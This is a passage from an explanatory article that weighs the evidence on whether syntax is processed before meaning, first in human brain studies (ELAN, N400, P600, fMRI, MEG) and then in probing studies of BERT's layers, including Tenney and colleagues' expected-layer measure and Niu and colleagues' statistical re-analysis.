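- *Die Bluse wurde am gebügelt* ("The blouse was on-the ironed"), where a noun should follow *am*.
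- *Die Wolke wurde oft gebügelt* ("The cloud was often ironed"), which is grammatical but absurd.
- *Die Wolke wurde am gebügelt* ("The cloud was on-the ironed"), which is both ungrammatical and absurd.

The grammatical sentence about the cloud produced an N400, but the ungrammatical one didn't, as if the grammatical error had kept the brain from noticing that clouds can't be ironed. Researchers call this semantic blocking. It is better evidence than the ELAN that processing meaning depends on processing grammar, because it shows how a grammatical error affects the response to meaning. The ELAN is an early response to grammar, which could occur even if the later response to meaning didn't depend on it.

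### Problems with the early response

Karsten Steinhauer and John Drury (2012) reviewed this research in *On the early left-anterior negativity (ELAN) in syntax studies*. Fewer than half of the studies they examined found an ELAN, and most of those that did used sentences like the German ones above. Fromont, Steinhauer and Royle (2020), in *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs*, explain what is wrong with these sentences.

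One problem is that the baseline can differ between the correct and incorrect sentences. The critical word *gebügelt* is the same in both, but the word before it is *oft* in the correct sentence and *am* in the incorrect one. Content words like *oft* tend to produce a larger N400 than function words like *am*, and this N400 can still be under way when the baseline is measured. Suppose it makes the baseline −1 microvolt in the correct sentence and 0 in the incorrect one, and the brain then responds identically to *gebügelt* in both. Subtracting the baselines raises the whole curve for the correct sentence by 1 microvolt, so the incorrect sentence appears more negative from the start, although the brain has not reacted to the error. Many researchers tried to avoid this by using the first 100 milliseconds after the word began as the baseline. But that forces the curves together during those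 100 milliseconds, so a difference left over from the previous word can look like a new response that starts at 100 milliseconds.

The other problem is that *gebügelt* isn't yet an error when it appears. German participles can serve as adjectives, and the sentence could have continued as *Die Bluse wurde am gebügelten Jackett befestigt* ("The blouse was pinned to the ironed jacket"). A listener who hears *am ge-* therefore has no reason to conclude that the sentence is ungrammatical. This also undermines semantic blocking. In *Die Wolke wurde am gebügelt*, the listener may not connect the ironing with the cloud because they are still waiting to hear what is ironed.

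Friederici has since accepted the point about baselines. Van der Burght, Friederici and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaning up the Brickyard*, cite Steinhauer and Drury and warn that subtracting the baseline can create an artificial effect if the preceding words differ between conditions. They recommend matching or balancing those words. Their warning doesn't show that every reported ELAN is an artefact.

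The brain can respond to some unexpected words within 200 milliseconds. In *Neural Mechanisms of Rapid Sensitivity to Syntactic Anomaly*, people read sentences such as *The thief was caught by for police*, and the wrong word, *for*, increased a response at the back of the head that peaks at around 170 milliseconds. The study attributes its detection of this effect to its focus on early visual responses, which few earlier experiments on grammar had examined. Readers who strongly expect *the* may quickly notice that the word on the screen looks different, without first working out its part of speech.

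Early responses can also involve information from outside grammar. In *Neurophysiological correlates of automatic integration of voice and gender information during grammatical processing*, people watched a film while hearing speech in which a verb's gender marking sometimes clashed with the speaker's voice. The clash produced an ELAN-like response between 130 and 170 milliseconds, although people later remembered little of the speech. This supports Friederici's idea that the early step is automatic. But a first phase that used only word class should not detect the clash, because whether a voice sounds male or female isn't part of sentence structure.

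### Does an error in grammar block meaning?

Semantic blocking has not held up well, and some of the contrary evidence comes from Friederici's own work. In the second experiment of *Differential task effects on semantic and syntactic processes as revealed by ERPs* (2002), Anja Hahne and Friederici told people to ignore the grammar, and found both an early negativity and an N400 for sentences that were wrong in both grammar and meaning. They concluded that the N400 reflects controlled processing, which people can direct, while the early step is independent of both meaning and task. This interpretation keeps the early step but weakens the claim that meaning depends on it, since changing the instructions was enough to let people process the meaning of a word that didn't fit the grammar.

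Fromont and colleagues also describe a replication in which members of their laboratory tested the original German sentences on almost 200 native speakers in seven groups. The sentences with both kinds of error produced an N400 in every group, and so did those with only a grammatical error.

For a cleaner test, Fromont and colleagues needed sentences in which the wrong word was immediately and unmistakably wrong and always followed the same word. French allows this because *le* can mean "him" or "the". *Elles osent le plaquer* means "They dare to tackle him", and *Elles ôtent le crapaud* means "They remove the toad". Swapping the last words makes both sentences ungrammatical, because *osent* requires a verb and *ôtent* requires a noun. Across the whole set, each noun and verb appeared in both correct and incorrect sentences, so differences between the words cancelled out. To vary meaning,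 the researchers put a sentence before each one that either prepared readers for the critical word or didn't. A sentence about a trip to a swamp prepares readers for "toad", while one about a game of hockey doesn't.

The analysis included 36 native speakers of Quebec French, who saw 80 sentences of each main type. Between 100 and 300 milliseconds, the curves for correct and incorrect sentences were practically the same. Between 350 and 500, errors in grammar, unprepared words and the combination all produced an N400:

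| Critical word | N400 compared with correct sentences |
|---|---|
| Wrong word class | −0.91 microvolts |
| Unprepared by the context | −1.31 microvolts |
| Both | −1.86 microvolts |

If bad grammar blocked the processing of meaning, the combination should have produced no larger an N400 than the wrong word class alone. The measured value did not differ reliably from −2.22 microvolts, the value expected if the two effects added up. The brain apparently reacted to both problems at about the same time.

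This is strong evidence against blocking, though it has limits. Replacing a verb with a noun also changes the word itself, so part of the N400 for wrong word class may reflect the unexpected word rather than its class. The absence of an ELAN is less conclusive, because syntax-first theorists have linked the ELAN more closely to listening than to reading. But Fromont and colleagues showed each word for 300 milliseconds, followed by a 200-millisecond blank, and Thomas Gunter and Friederici had said that readers should produce an ELAN under those conditions. Steinhauer co-wrote both this study and the original critique, so independent evidence is valuable. *Mandarin Chinese L1 and L2 complex sentence reading reveals a consistent electrophysiological pattern* (2023) provides some. Both native speakers and learners showed N400-like and P600-like responses to combined errors, but no ELAN.

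Research on speech also casts doubt on a strict order of syntax before meaning. Hagoort (2008) reports that listeners begin to fit a word's meaning into the context before they have heard enough of the word to identify it. At that point, they may not know its grammatical class either. The opening sounds may sometimes suggest a class, but it is hard to see how the brain could always settle the class before turning to meaning.

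Most of these experiments assume that responses to errors reveal how people process correct sentences. Gouvea and colleagues question this assumption. The ELAN might come from a system that detects errors, and the brain may not notice mistakes in the same order as it analyses normal speech.

### *The hearty meal was devouring*

Results from sentences with no grammatical error challenged the late stage of Friederici's model. Albert Kim and Lee Osterhout (2005), in *The Independence of Combinatory Semantic Processing*, had people read sentences like *The hearty meal was devouring the kids*. The sentence is grammatical but absurd, so one would expect an N400 at *devouring*. Instead, Kim and Osterhout found a P600 and no increase in the N400. When the subject was something nobody would devour, as in *The dusty tabletops were devouring*, they found an N400 and no P600.

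Kim and Osterhout argued that meals and devouring go together so naturally that readers took the meal to be what was devoured. The ending *-ing* rules out this interpretation, so readers treated it as a mistake, as if the sentence should have said *devoured*. If so, meaning guided the interpretation and overrode the grammar, which is the opposite of what a syntax-first model predicts.

The three-phase model can explain the P600 but not the missing N400. Its first phase would finish normally, because *devouring* belongs to a word class that can follow *was*. Its last phase combines grammar with meaning, so a conflict between them should produce a P600. But if the brain has already built a structure in which the meal does the devouring, the absurdity should produce an N400 in the second phase.

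*Getting Real about Semantic Illusions* (Harm Brouwer, Hartmut Fitz and John Hoeks, 2012) proposes instead that the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of working that meaning into an understanding of what the speaker is saying. *Meal* makes *devouring* easy to retrieve, so the N400 is small, but a meal that devours children is hard to make sense of, so the P600 is large. The tabletops are harder to explain, because a tabletop that devours something should also be hard to make sense of and so produce a large P600. Brouwer and his colleagues answer that a large N400 can hide a P600, since the two waves have opposite signs and overlap in time. The French data give this some support, because words that were odd only in meaning also produced a small P600.

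Their account also predicts a P600 when a sentence is grammatical and sensible but leaves the reader with an incomplete picture. *Questions Left Unanswered* (2013) tested this with questions about what two people, such as a mayor and an alderman, had each done. The answer said what only one of them had done, and readers produced a P600 between 600 and 900 milliseconds after the word that made this clear. That word was an adverb where the question had led readers to expect a verb. Readers also produced an early negative wave at the front of the head, between 150 and 350 milliseconds after the word, which resembled an ELAN. If this early wave reflects word class, then readers' understanding of the question influenced it, which should not happen if the first phase uses only local grammar.

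Brouwer's account still has a fixed order, with retrieval before integration. But retrieval provides both a word's class and its meaning, and integration uses both, so syntax doesn't come before meaning.

### Do syntax and word meaning occupy different regions?

If the brain handled grammar in one place and meaning in another, it would be easier to imagine one finishing before the other began. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues looked for such a division in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network* (2020). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in the blood supply to active brain tissue. The position of language areas varies between people, so they first located these areas in each of 49 people by comparing activity for sentences with that for lists of nonsense words. This gave them six left-hemisphere regions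 per person, which they tested in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 22 people read sentences in which a verb had an unsuitable meaning, a wrong grammatical ending or an unusual font. Unsuitable meanings produced more activity than wrong endings in five of the six regions. Wrong endings did not produce reliably more activity than the unusual font in any of them.

The second experiment used the fact that the brain responds less to repeated material. Fourteen people read pairs of sentences. Some pairs kept the structure but replaced the words with near-synonyms. Others kept the words but changed the structure, such as by following *The protestor quoted the leader* with a passive. If a region is devoted to syntax, its response should recover only when the structure changes. The response recovered in both cases in five of the six regions, and no region's response recovered reliably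 more in one case than in the other.

In the third experiment, 15 people judged whether two sentences that differed in either one word or their structure had the same meaning. Two regions responded more strongly to the word changes, and no region responded more strongly to the structural changes. Fedorenko and colleagues also searched within the regions for small patches that preferred syntax. They found only a slight preference in one area in the second experiment, and it would not have remained significant after correcting for the number of regions tested.

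The first experiment is the least convincing of the three, because an absurd verb may disturb readers more than a wrong ending does. The second is a fairer comparison, but 14 people may be too few to detect a small difference. The nerve cells that handle grammar and those that handle meaning could also be too close together for fMRI to separate.

Researchers who hold the words constant have found responses to syntax by itself. *Lists with and without Syntax* (Law and Pylkkänen, 2021) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and is about as fast as EEG. People read the same three nouns either in a sentence (*The eccentric man hoarded lamps, dolls, guitars*) or at the end of a longer list. The nouns do not form phrases with one another in either case, but they produced more activity in the sentence, starting at about 250 to 300 milliseconds.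 *Left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to syntax within conceptually matched Arabic expressions* (Matar, Dirani and colleagues, 2021) used Arabic because adding or removing the word for "the" can turn "a purple chair" into "The chair is purple" or "the purple chair". These changes hardly affect the concepts, but they altered activity towards the back of the left temporal lobe.

These results show that a region is sensitive to syntax, which Fedorenko and colleagues accept, but they do not show that it responds more strongly to syntax than to word meaning. Researchers also disagree about where the main region for syntax would be. Van der Burght and colleagues note that studies of English tend to point to the back of the temporal lobe and studies of German to the lower frontal lobe. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*, damage to any part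 of the language network leads to similar difficulties with syntax.

Syntax still matters even though it shares brain regions with meaning. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* (2024) reports that these regions respond fully only when people can work out a structure, even if they have to reconstruct it from scrambled words. The study concludes that the network's main function is to combine meanings with the help of syntax. The location of brain activity doesn't show whether syntax or meaning comes first. The same tissue could process grammar at 200 milliseconds and meaning at 400, and the fMRI scans by Fedorenko and colleagues would miss the difference because they recorded only one image every two seconds.

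### Several levels at once

Newer studies record people's brain activity as they listen to stories, rather than to sentences containing errors. In *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) used MEG to record 21 people as they listened to two hours of audiobooks. They then recovered 54 features of the speech from the MEG recordings using linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of measurements. Researchers use probes in a similar way to recover features from a language model's layers. The 54 features, which the team grouped into six levels, ranged from speech sounds through word class and phrase structure to meaning.

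All six levels were recoverable at the same time from 40 milliseconds before the end of a word until 230 milliseconds after it. Words lasted 293 milliseconds on average, so this period runs from roughly 250 to 520 milliseconds after the start of a typical word and covers all of Friederici's second phase. Higher levels became recoverable earlier and stayed so for longer. Word class became recoverable 170 milliseconds before the end of the word and speech sounds only 40 before, while the measure of meaning was recoverable throughout the period examined. Part of this gap is expected, because the speech sound tested was the last one in the word. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they measured from the beginning of words, and they suggest that listeners use context to predict the more abstract features before they hear the word.

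The measure of meaning calls for caution because it used lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur near one another, so it reflects the surrounding context as well as the word itself. One of the two syntactic levels, which tracks the listener's position in the sentence structure, changes slowly and partly coincides with pauses. Gwilliams and colleagues warn that this may partly explain its long duration. They also point out that information may linger in the brain after it has served its purpose. Like a probe, their method reveals a read-out order. It shows that the brain doesn't discard one level before it represents the next, but one level could still depend on another while both are present. Gwilliams and colleagues consider their results compatible with both good-enough and syntax-first models.

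They say their order differs from the traditional one because they recovered the features themselves, such as whether a word is a noun, whereas most ERP studies measure the reaction to something unexpected. Studies of reactions to unexpected features in continuous speech find the usual order, with responses to sounds before responses to syntax and meaning. The brain may therefore represent an expected noun before it arrives and still need a few hundred milliseconds to react if a verb comes instead.

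That sequence runs from sound to language, and the one from the N400 to the P600 is also well established, but neither puts syntax before meaning. The remaining case for syntax coming first rests on the ELAN. *Gateway to Syntax* (2026) still lists it among the responses relatively specific to syntax and calls Friederici's model highly influential. To support the timing claim, researchers would need to find an ELAN in speech when the preceding words are the same and the error is unmistakable. To support the claim that processing meaning depends on syntax, they would also need to show that the same errors prevent an N400.

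## What is the evidence that layers go from syntax to meaning?

Researchers can examine a language model far more closely than a brain, because they can probe the exact vector for every word at every layer. In 2018 and 2019, several groups did this and reported that grammar was easiest to recover from lower layers and meaning from higher ones. The groups used quite different tests and counted quite different things as grammar and meaning.

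### The order before BERT

An early version of the claim appeared in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word vectors. The paper reported that the lower layer captured aspects of syntax, such as word class, and the upper layer captured which sense a word has in its context. But two layers are too few to show much of an order, and when Tenney and colleagues later gave probes access to all of ELMo's layers, the probes relied most on the first of the two for every task, including the semantic ones.

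Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, looked for the order in deeper networks of three designs. They compared LSTMs of two and four layers with a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. An LSTM, the design ELMo uses, reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Each layer of a convolutional network combines a word with a few of its neighbours. Each network was a pair, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and the researchers joined the two vectors for each word.

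A simple probe recovered word class best from the bottom layer of the LSTMs, the second layer of the transformer and the third layer of the convolutional network. To test for phrases, the researchers had a probe label every possible stretch of words in a sentence, then assembled the labels into a tree. The best layers reached almost 80 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, while word vectors without context reached 18. The best layers for phrases were the same as the best layers for word class, or higher in the network.

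The researchers tested meaning using pronouns, without training a probe. In 904 sentences, they compared the vector of a pronoun such as *it* with the vectors of the preceding nouns that matched it in number, and chose the most similar noun. This method found the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases at the best layers, which were near the top of each network. Always choosing the first matching noun in the sentence would have been right 47% of the time.

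Peters and colleagues explained this order by distance. A word's class depends mainly on the word and its close neighbours, a phrase depends on a little more of the sentence, and a pronoun may refer to something much further back. But if distance explains the order, grammatical information should also appear late when it depends on distant words.

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, found a similar progression within syntax. They probed for a word's part of speech, the type of the smallest phrase containing it, and the types of the next two larger phrases. In a network trained to label semantic roles, the type of the smallest phrase was easiest to recover one layer above the best layer for part of speech, and the types of the two larger phrases one layer above that. All four tasks are syntactic, so a progression through the layers can occur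 without any step from syntax to meaning.

### Surface, syntax and semantics in BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, put the 12-layer version of BERT through ten existing tests. For each sentence, the probe received a single vector, which belongs to a special marker that BERT places at the start of its input. The tests fell into three groups:

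| Group | What the probe had to determine | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 |
| Surface | Which words the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of the main phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 6 |
| Semantic | Whether the object is singular or plural | 7 |
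| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 12 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The table supports the first part, but it shows the syntactic tests peaking at layers 6, 7 and 9, and all but one of the semantic tests peaking at the same three layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, calls the conclusion surprising for this reason. The exception, which tests for a word that doesn't belong, is also an unusual test of meaning. BERT's last layers are the most specialised for predicting hidden words, so they may be good at this test whether or not they are where BERT works out what sentences mean.

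In a second experiment in the same study, Jawahar and colleagues grouped the vectors of short phrases by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the types of phrase. The match was best at layer 1 and about half as good at layer 12. This is compatible with the finding that the sequence of main phrases is easiest to recover at layer 7, because grouping vectors by similarity reveals what most influences them, while a trained probe can find information that has only a small influence.

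Jawahar and colleagues' most informative experiment tested a single rule of grammar, that a verb must agree with its subject in number. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb must agree with *keys*, but the singular noun *cabinet* comes in between. They hid the verb and trained a probe to predict whether it was singular or plural. Without a misleading noun, the subject was on average 1.5 words from the verb, and the probe was right 91% of the time at layer 1. With one misleading noun, it was right 40% of the time at layer 1 and 76% at layer 8. With four, its accuracy rose from 20% at layer 1 to 49% at layer 9, no better than chance.

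The same rule applies in all of these sentences, but a probe can recover the answer at layer 1 in the easy ones and only at much higher layers in the hard ones. So a syntactic task can look early or late depending on which sentences researchers choose. To show that meaning itself causes later processing, they would need to compare semantic and syntactic tests of similar difficulty over similar distances.

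### The eight tasks behind the pipeline

Tenney and colleagues ran a broader study than the earlier ones, using eight tasks from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which had put a range of standard labelling problems into one format. In each task, the researchers mark one or two stretches of words, called spans, and a probe predicts the label. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. To label *brand* as a noun, for example, it receives only the vector for *brand*, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in that vector.

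The table gives the F1 scores that *What do you learn from context?* reports for the 24-layer version of BERT, first for a probe with only the word vectors from layer 0 and then for one with access to all layers:

| Task | Example of a correct label | Layer 0 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | *Brand* is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | *Is a global brand* is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
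| Dependencies | In *Atmosphere is always fun*, *atmosphere* is the subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | *Disney* is an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | In *Mary pushed John*, Mary is the pusher | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | *Disney* and a later *it* are the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | Mary is aware of pushing John | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | The pressure caused the burst | 56.2 | 82.4 |

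The first three tasks are syntactic, and Tenney and colleagues treat the others, apart from entities, as more or less semantic. But some of the semantic tasks require little understanding. For relations, the word *caused* often reveals the answer. A probe given the words of the sentence in no particular order achieved more than 70% of the improvement that ELMo's full vectors allowed.

BERT's results reflect the overlap between semantic roles and syntax. Access to all layers raised scores for core roles, such as the one who acts and the one acted upon, from 76.3 to 94.6. Scores for other roles, such as purpose and cause, started at about the same level but rose only to 86.9. Core roles are most closely tied to subjects and objects, so much of BERT's success with semantic roles may come from grammar.

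The tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. *What do you learn from context?* compared ELMo with a probe that was given only the word vectors in a window of two words to either side. This probe matched ELMo on constituents and reached 80% to 90% of its performance on parts of speech, dependencies and core semantic roles. The gap was larger on coreference, proto-roles and the other semantic roles. Any network that gathers nearby information before distant information would therefore tend to put these tasks in roughly the order of the old software pipeline.

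### Turning layers into a single number

Tenney and colleagues kept BERT fixed and measured the position of each task in two ways. In the first, a probe receives a mixture of all the layers. If h(ℓ) is a word's vector at layer ℓ, the mixture is

h = γ × Σ s(ℓ) × h(ℓ),

where γ adjusts the overall size and the weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns the weights during training, so a large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer number according to these weights:

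centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ), from layer 0 to the last layer.

A high centre of gravity can mean that the probe relies on high layers, but a value near the middle is ambiguous. If a probe gave equal weight to layers 0 to 24, its centre of gravity would be 12, the same as if it had used only layer 12.

For the second measure, Tenney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each depth. One probe sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, the next sees layers 0 to 2, and so on. Because each probe keeps access to all the layers below, information that BERT has overwritten at a higher layer is still available to it. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement over the previous probe:

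Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1).

The *expected layer* is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), from layer 1 to the last layer.

The measure leaves out examples that the probe labels correctly at layer 0, without context, and examples that it still gets wrong at the last layer. It roughly estimates the layer at which the probe starts to get the remaining examples right.

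Suppose that a model has four layers above the word vectors and that probes for two tasks get these scores:

| Probe sees layers up to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Task B | 60 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 84 |

The gains for task A are 20, 8, 2 and 0, so its expected layer is

(1×20 + 2×8 + 3×2 + 4×0) / 30 = 1.4.

The gains for task B are 12, 4, 4 and 4, so its expected layer is

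(1×12 + 2×4 + 3×4 + 4×4) / 24 = 2.0.

Task A comes before task B on this measure, but both improve most at layer 1 and keep improving at layers 2 and 3. B has already made half of its total gain by layer 1. The scores give no evidence that the model finishes A before it starts B. Task B has a higher expected layer because its later gains are spread more evenly. In a real pipeline, we would expect B's score to stay near 60 until A had almost stopped improving.

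### What Tenney and colleagues found

In both versions of BERT, Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. They reported the same general trend for both measures, though Niu and colleagues later questioned this on statistical grounds. This order omits three of the eight tasks. Two of them, proto-roles and relations, have no clear place in it. The paper's abstract places the third, entities, between parsing and semantic roles, but their expected layer is low because many names, such as *Disney*, need little context.

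For proto-roles and relations, the probes gave nearly equal weight to every layer, and their scores improved gradually through almost the whole network. Information for the syntactic tasks was concentrated in fewer layers. Tenney and colleagues could not tell whether BERT represents the right semantic categories poorly or whether meaning is harder to localise. Either way, scores on the semantic tasks start improving before scores on the syntactic tasks stop. If a task's improvement is spread evenly over layers 1 to 24, its expected layer is 12.5. That is later than the expected layer of a task whose scores improve mostly in the early layers, even though both start improving together.

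For many tasks, the gains were also largest surprisingly early, in the first seven of the 24 layers. Niu and colleagues point out that all eight tasks peak in the first four layers, six of them in layer 1. Tenney and colleagues suspected the probes were using shortcuts, since simple statistical clues are enough for many examples and only the difficult ones need more layers. This fits the agreement experiment, where a probe at layer 1 did well except when a misleading noun came between subject and verb.

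The mixing weights were largest much higher up, mostly between layers 9 and 20, and tended to peak at or just above the last layer that still improved the score. A probe that can use every layer apparently gives the most weight to layers where the difficult examples can be labeled too. The layer where BERT "has" information about parts of speech therefore depends on the measure, since the gains show where most words become easy to label and the weights show where the information is most useful to the probe.

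This difference may explain some of the conflicting results that Rogers and colleagues describe. Nelson Liu and colleagues probed BERT in 2019 and found that middle layers were best for both parts of speech and short phrases, which Tenney and colleagues had placed early. The two studies used different tasks and different methods, so we can't attribute the disagreement to either alone. Rogers and colleagues report wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. That is compatible with early gains, but it means "syntax at the bottom" is a poor summary.

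In both the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, the information for each task was concentrated at roughly the same relative depth, rather than at the same layer number. So a task's position doesn't depend only on the minimum number of layers needed to compute it. It probably also depends on what the top layers must do to predict missing words.

### *He smoked Toronto* and *China Today*

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the 12-layer BERT, because averages can hide variation. One begins *he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits*. In this baseball report, *smoked* means "soundly beat" and *Toronto* is a team. The probe for entities first labels *Toronto* as a place. By layer 2 or 3, according to their conference poster, the probe for semantic roles has identified Toronto as the one that gets smoked. The entity label changes from place to organisation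 only between layers 3 and 7. A pipeline that recognised names before assigning roles would have produced the opposite order.

The other sentence begins *china today blacked out a cnn interview*. *China Today* is the name of a broadcaster here, but the probes first label *today* as a common noun, a date and an indication of when something happened. According to the poster, the part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity type changes to organisation in layers 4 and 5, and the broadcaster is identified as the one doing the blacking out in layers 6 to 9. Although the early labels were wrong, they were corrected in the order of the pipeline.

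Tenney and colleagues took such cases as evidence that BERT uses high-level information to settle low-level decisions. This resembles an interactive model of reading, but neither sentence quite shows meaning influencing grammar. In the first, the two labels that switch places are a semantic role and an entity type, neither of which is purely grammatical. BERT could have started with the grammar, recognising that *Toronto* is the object of *smoked*, then inferred that Toronto was the one smoked, and used this to recognise a team. In *china today*, the part of speech starts to change before the other labels do.

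An example in the paper's appendix is better evidence. In it, *today* is the name of a television show. By layer 4, the entity probe's label for the word has changed from a date to the title of a work, and the labels for the phrase and the part of speech change afterwards. This is the reversal an interactive theorist would want to see, because the label for what the word refers to changes before the labels for its grammar. Another appendix sentence, about a *petro basque spill*, shows the opposite order. The probes identify *basque* as part of a proper noun at layer 2, and their label for the type of phrase changes in layers 3 and 4.

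It is hard to know how common reversals are. Tenney and colleagues selected sentences for which the probes' predictions were uncertain for at least two labels, and showed only a few of them. The published paper says that BERT "often" departs from the usual order, while an earlier abstract on Google's page for the paper says "occasionally", and neither gives a count. Selecting ambiguous sentences is a sensible way to find revisions, but it doesn't show how BERT processes ordinary ones.

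The order of two changes also doesn't show that one caused the other. Each curve comes from a series of separately trained probes, and probes for different tasks don't share results. The words *playoffs*, *hits* and *stolen bases* all suggest sport, so they could have led BERT towards both the right role and the right entity type, with probes able to recover the role a few layers sooner.

Even if meaning did cause the revisions, they would not rule out the syntax-first account of reading, which also allows meaning to correct a first analysis. Syntax-first and interactive theorists disagree about what determines that first analysis, and BERT's first analysis of *Toronto* fits neither account well, because at layer 0 the probe's label can only reflect what the word usually refers to, a city.

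What happens next looks more like the constraint-based theory. The probes assign a probability to each label, and these probabilities can shift over several layers, much as the competing analyses in McRae and colleagues' model shift over several cycles. But a reader who has just reached *Toronto* has not yet seen *playoffs*, whereas BERT can use that word in its first layer. BERT therefore revises with all the evidence available, while human readers often revise in response to new words.

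Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory. They had studied only one model, and they said further research would have to show whether the trends hold more generally. They also warned that their probes may have missed some of the information in BERT. Probes cannot show how BERT uses the information they find, so Tenney and colleagues recommended combining them with studies of what models actually do. Even so, by 2022 the pipeline had become widely accepted both among people who study BERT and among those who use it in applications, according to Niu and colleagues.

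## Does the ordering survive closer checks of the method?

Most of the evidence for the pipeline came from reading layer numbers off tables and charts. Niu and colleagues calculated how closely those numbers follow the order from syntax to meaning, and found that the result depends on the choice of tasks and measure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) still describes the pipeline as the emerging consensus. Other researchers have asked whether the order reflects something simpler than syntax and meaning, such as task difficulty or the distance between the relevant words.

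### How strong is the correlation?

Niu and colleagues started with the ten tests that Jawahar and colleagues had run on BERT. They gave the surface tests rank 1, the syntactic tests rank 2 and the semantic tests rank 3, and compared these ranks with the layer at which each test peaked. For this they used Kendall's τ (tau), a correlation that depends only on order. Take every pair of tests. Let C be the number of pairs in which the higher-ranked test peaks at the higher layer, and D the number in which it peaks at the lower one. Let G be the number of pairs with different ranks and L the number with different peak layers. Then

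τ = (C − D) / √(G × L).

For all ten tests, C is 24, D is 3, G is 31 and L is 40, so τ is 0.596, a moderate correlation. But 16 of the 24 pairs in the right order compare a surface test with a syntactic or semantic one. Without the surface tests, τ falls to 0.269. When each remaining syntactic test is paired with each semantic test, the semantic test peaks at a higher layer in eight pairs, the syntactic test does in three, and four pairs tie.

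Because several tests share a peak layer, Niu and colleagues also assigned each test a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. The correlation was then 0.455 with the surface tests. Without them it was 0.049, with eight pairs in pipeline order and seven in reverse. Small changes in accuracy can move a peak by several layers. On the tense test, for example, the scores for layers 6 to 11 differ by no more than 0.3%.

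The result also depends on which tests count as tests of meaning. Moving the three disputed tests, for tense and number, to the syntactic group raises τ to about 0.60, and no syntactic test then peaks above a semantic one. This is weak support for the pipeline because only two semantic tests remain, one for a replaced word and one for swapped clauses. The eight tests don't establish an order, and they are too few to rule one out. The data from Jawahar and colleagues do support the claim that surface information comes first.

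Niu and colleagues numbered Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks in pipeline order, from parts of speech to relations. They then correlated these numbers with each task's expected layer and centre of gravity, using Pearson's r, which measures how close two sets of numbers come to a straight line. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005) but weak for the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). Unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong as the weaker one 44% of the time.

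This weakness comes partly from proto-roles and relations, which are numbered last although their nearly even layer weights put them near the middle of the network. Tenney and colleagues had not claimed a clear position for either task, so the test is somewhat harsher than their original claim warrants. But it shows that the two measures stop agreeing when the most semantic tasks are included.

### Can one average layer numbers?

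Niu and colleagues also object to the expected layer itself. Layer numbers are ordinal, so the step from layer 1 to layer 2 need not equal the step from layer 11 to layer 12, but an average treats the steps as equal. Suppose one task makes half of its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 12, and another makes all of its gain at layer 6. Their expected layers are 6.5 and 6, so the first task comes later. But if each layer in the upper half of the network did half as much processing as a layer in the lower half, layer 12 would count as 9. The first task would then average 5 and come earlier.

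This objection affects only some comparisons. If one task has reached a larger share of its total gain than another at every layer, stretching the layer scale can't reverse their order. Layer numbers also have a real meaning, since they are the number of computing steps so far. The objection matters for tasks whose gains are spread across distant layers, and those are the semantic tasks.

Niu and colleagues measured the scatter by calculating how far each task's gains depart from an even spread over the layers. This departure correlated with the pipeline order (r = −0.869, p = 0.005) almost as strongly as the expected layer did, and gains were more even towards the semantic end. Most tasks gain most at layer 1, so scattered gains alone could give the semantic tasks a later average layer.

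They then tried a comparison that needs no averaging. For each task, they ranked the 24 layers by the size of their gains and correlated this ranking with layer order. A value of 1 would mean that every layer adds less than the one below. The values ran from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations, and they still followed the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02). The trend from grammar to meaning therefore survives the objection about ordinal numbers, but the exact sequence changes, because coreference (0.428) now looks slightly shallower than constituents (0.413). All eight values are positive, so the gains tend to shrink with depth even for the most semantic tasks.

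### GridLoc

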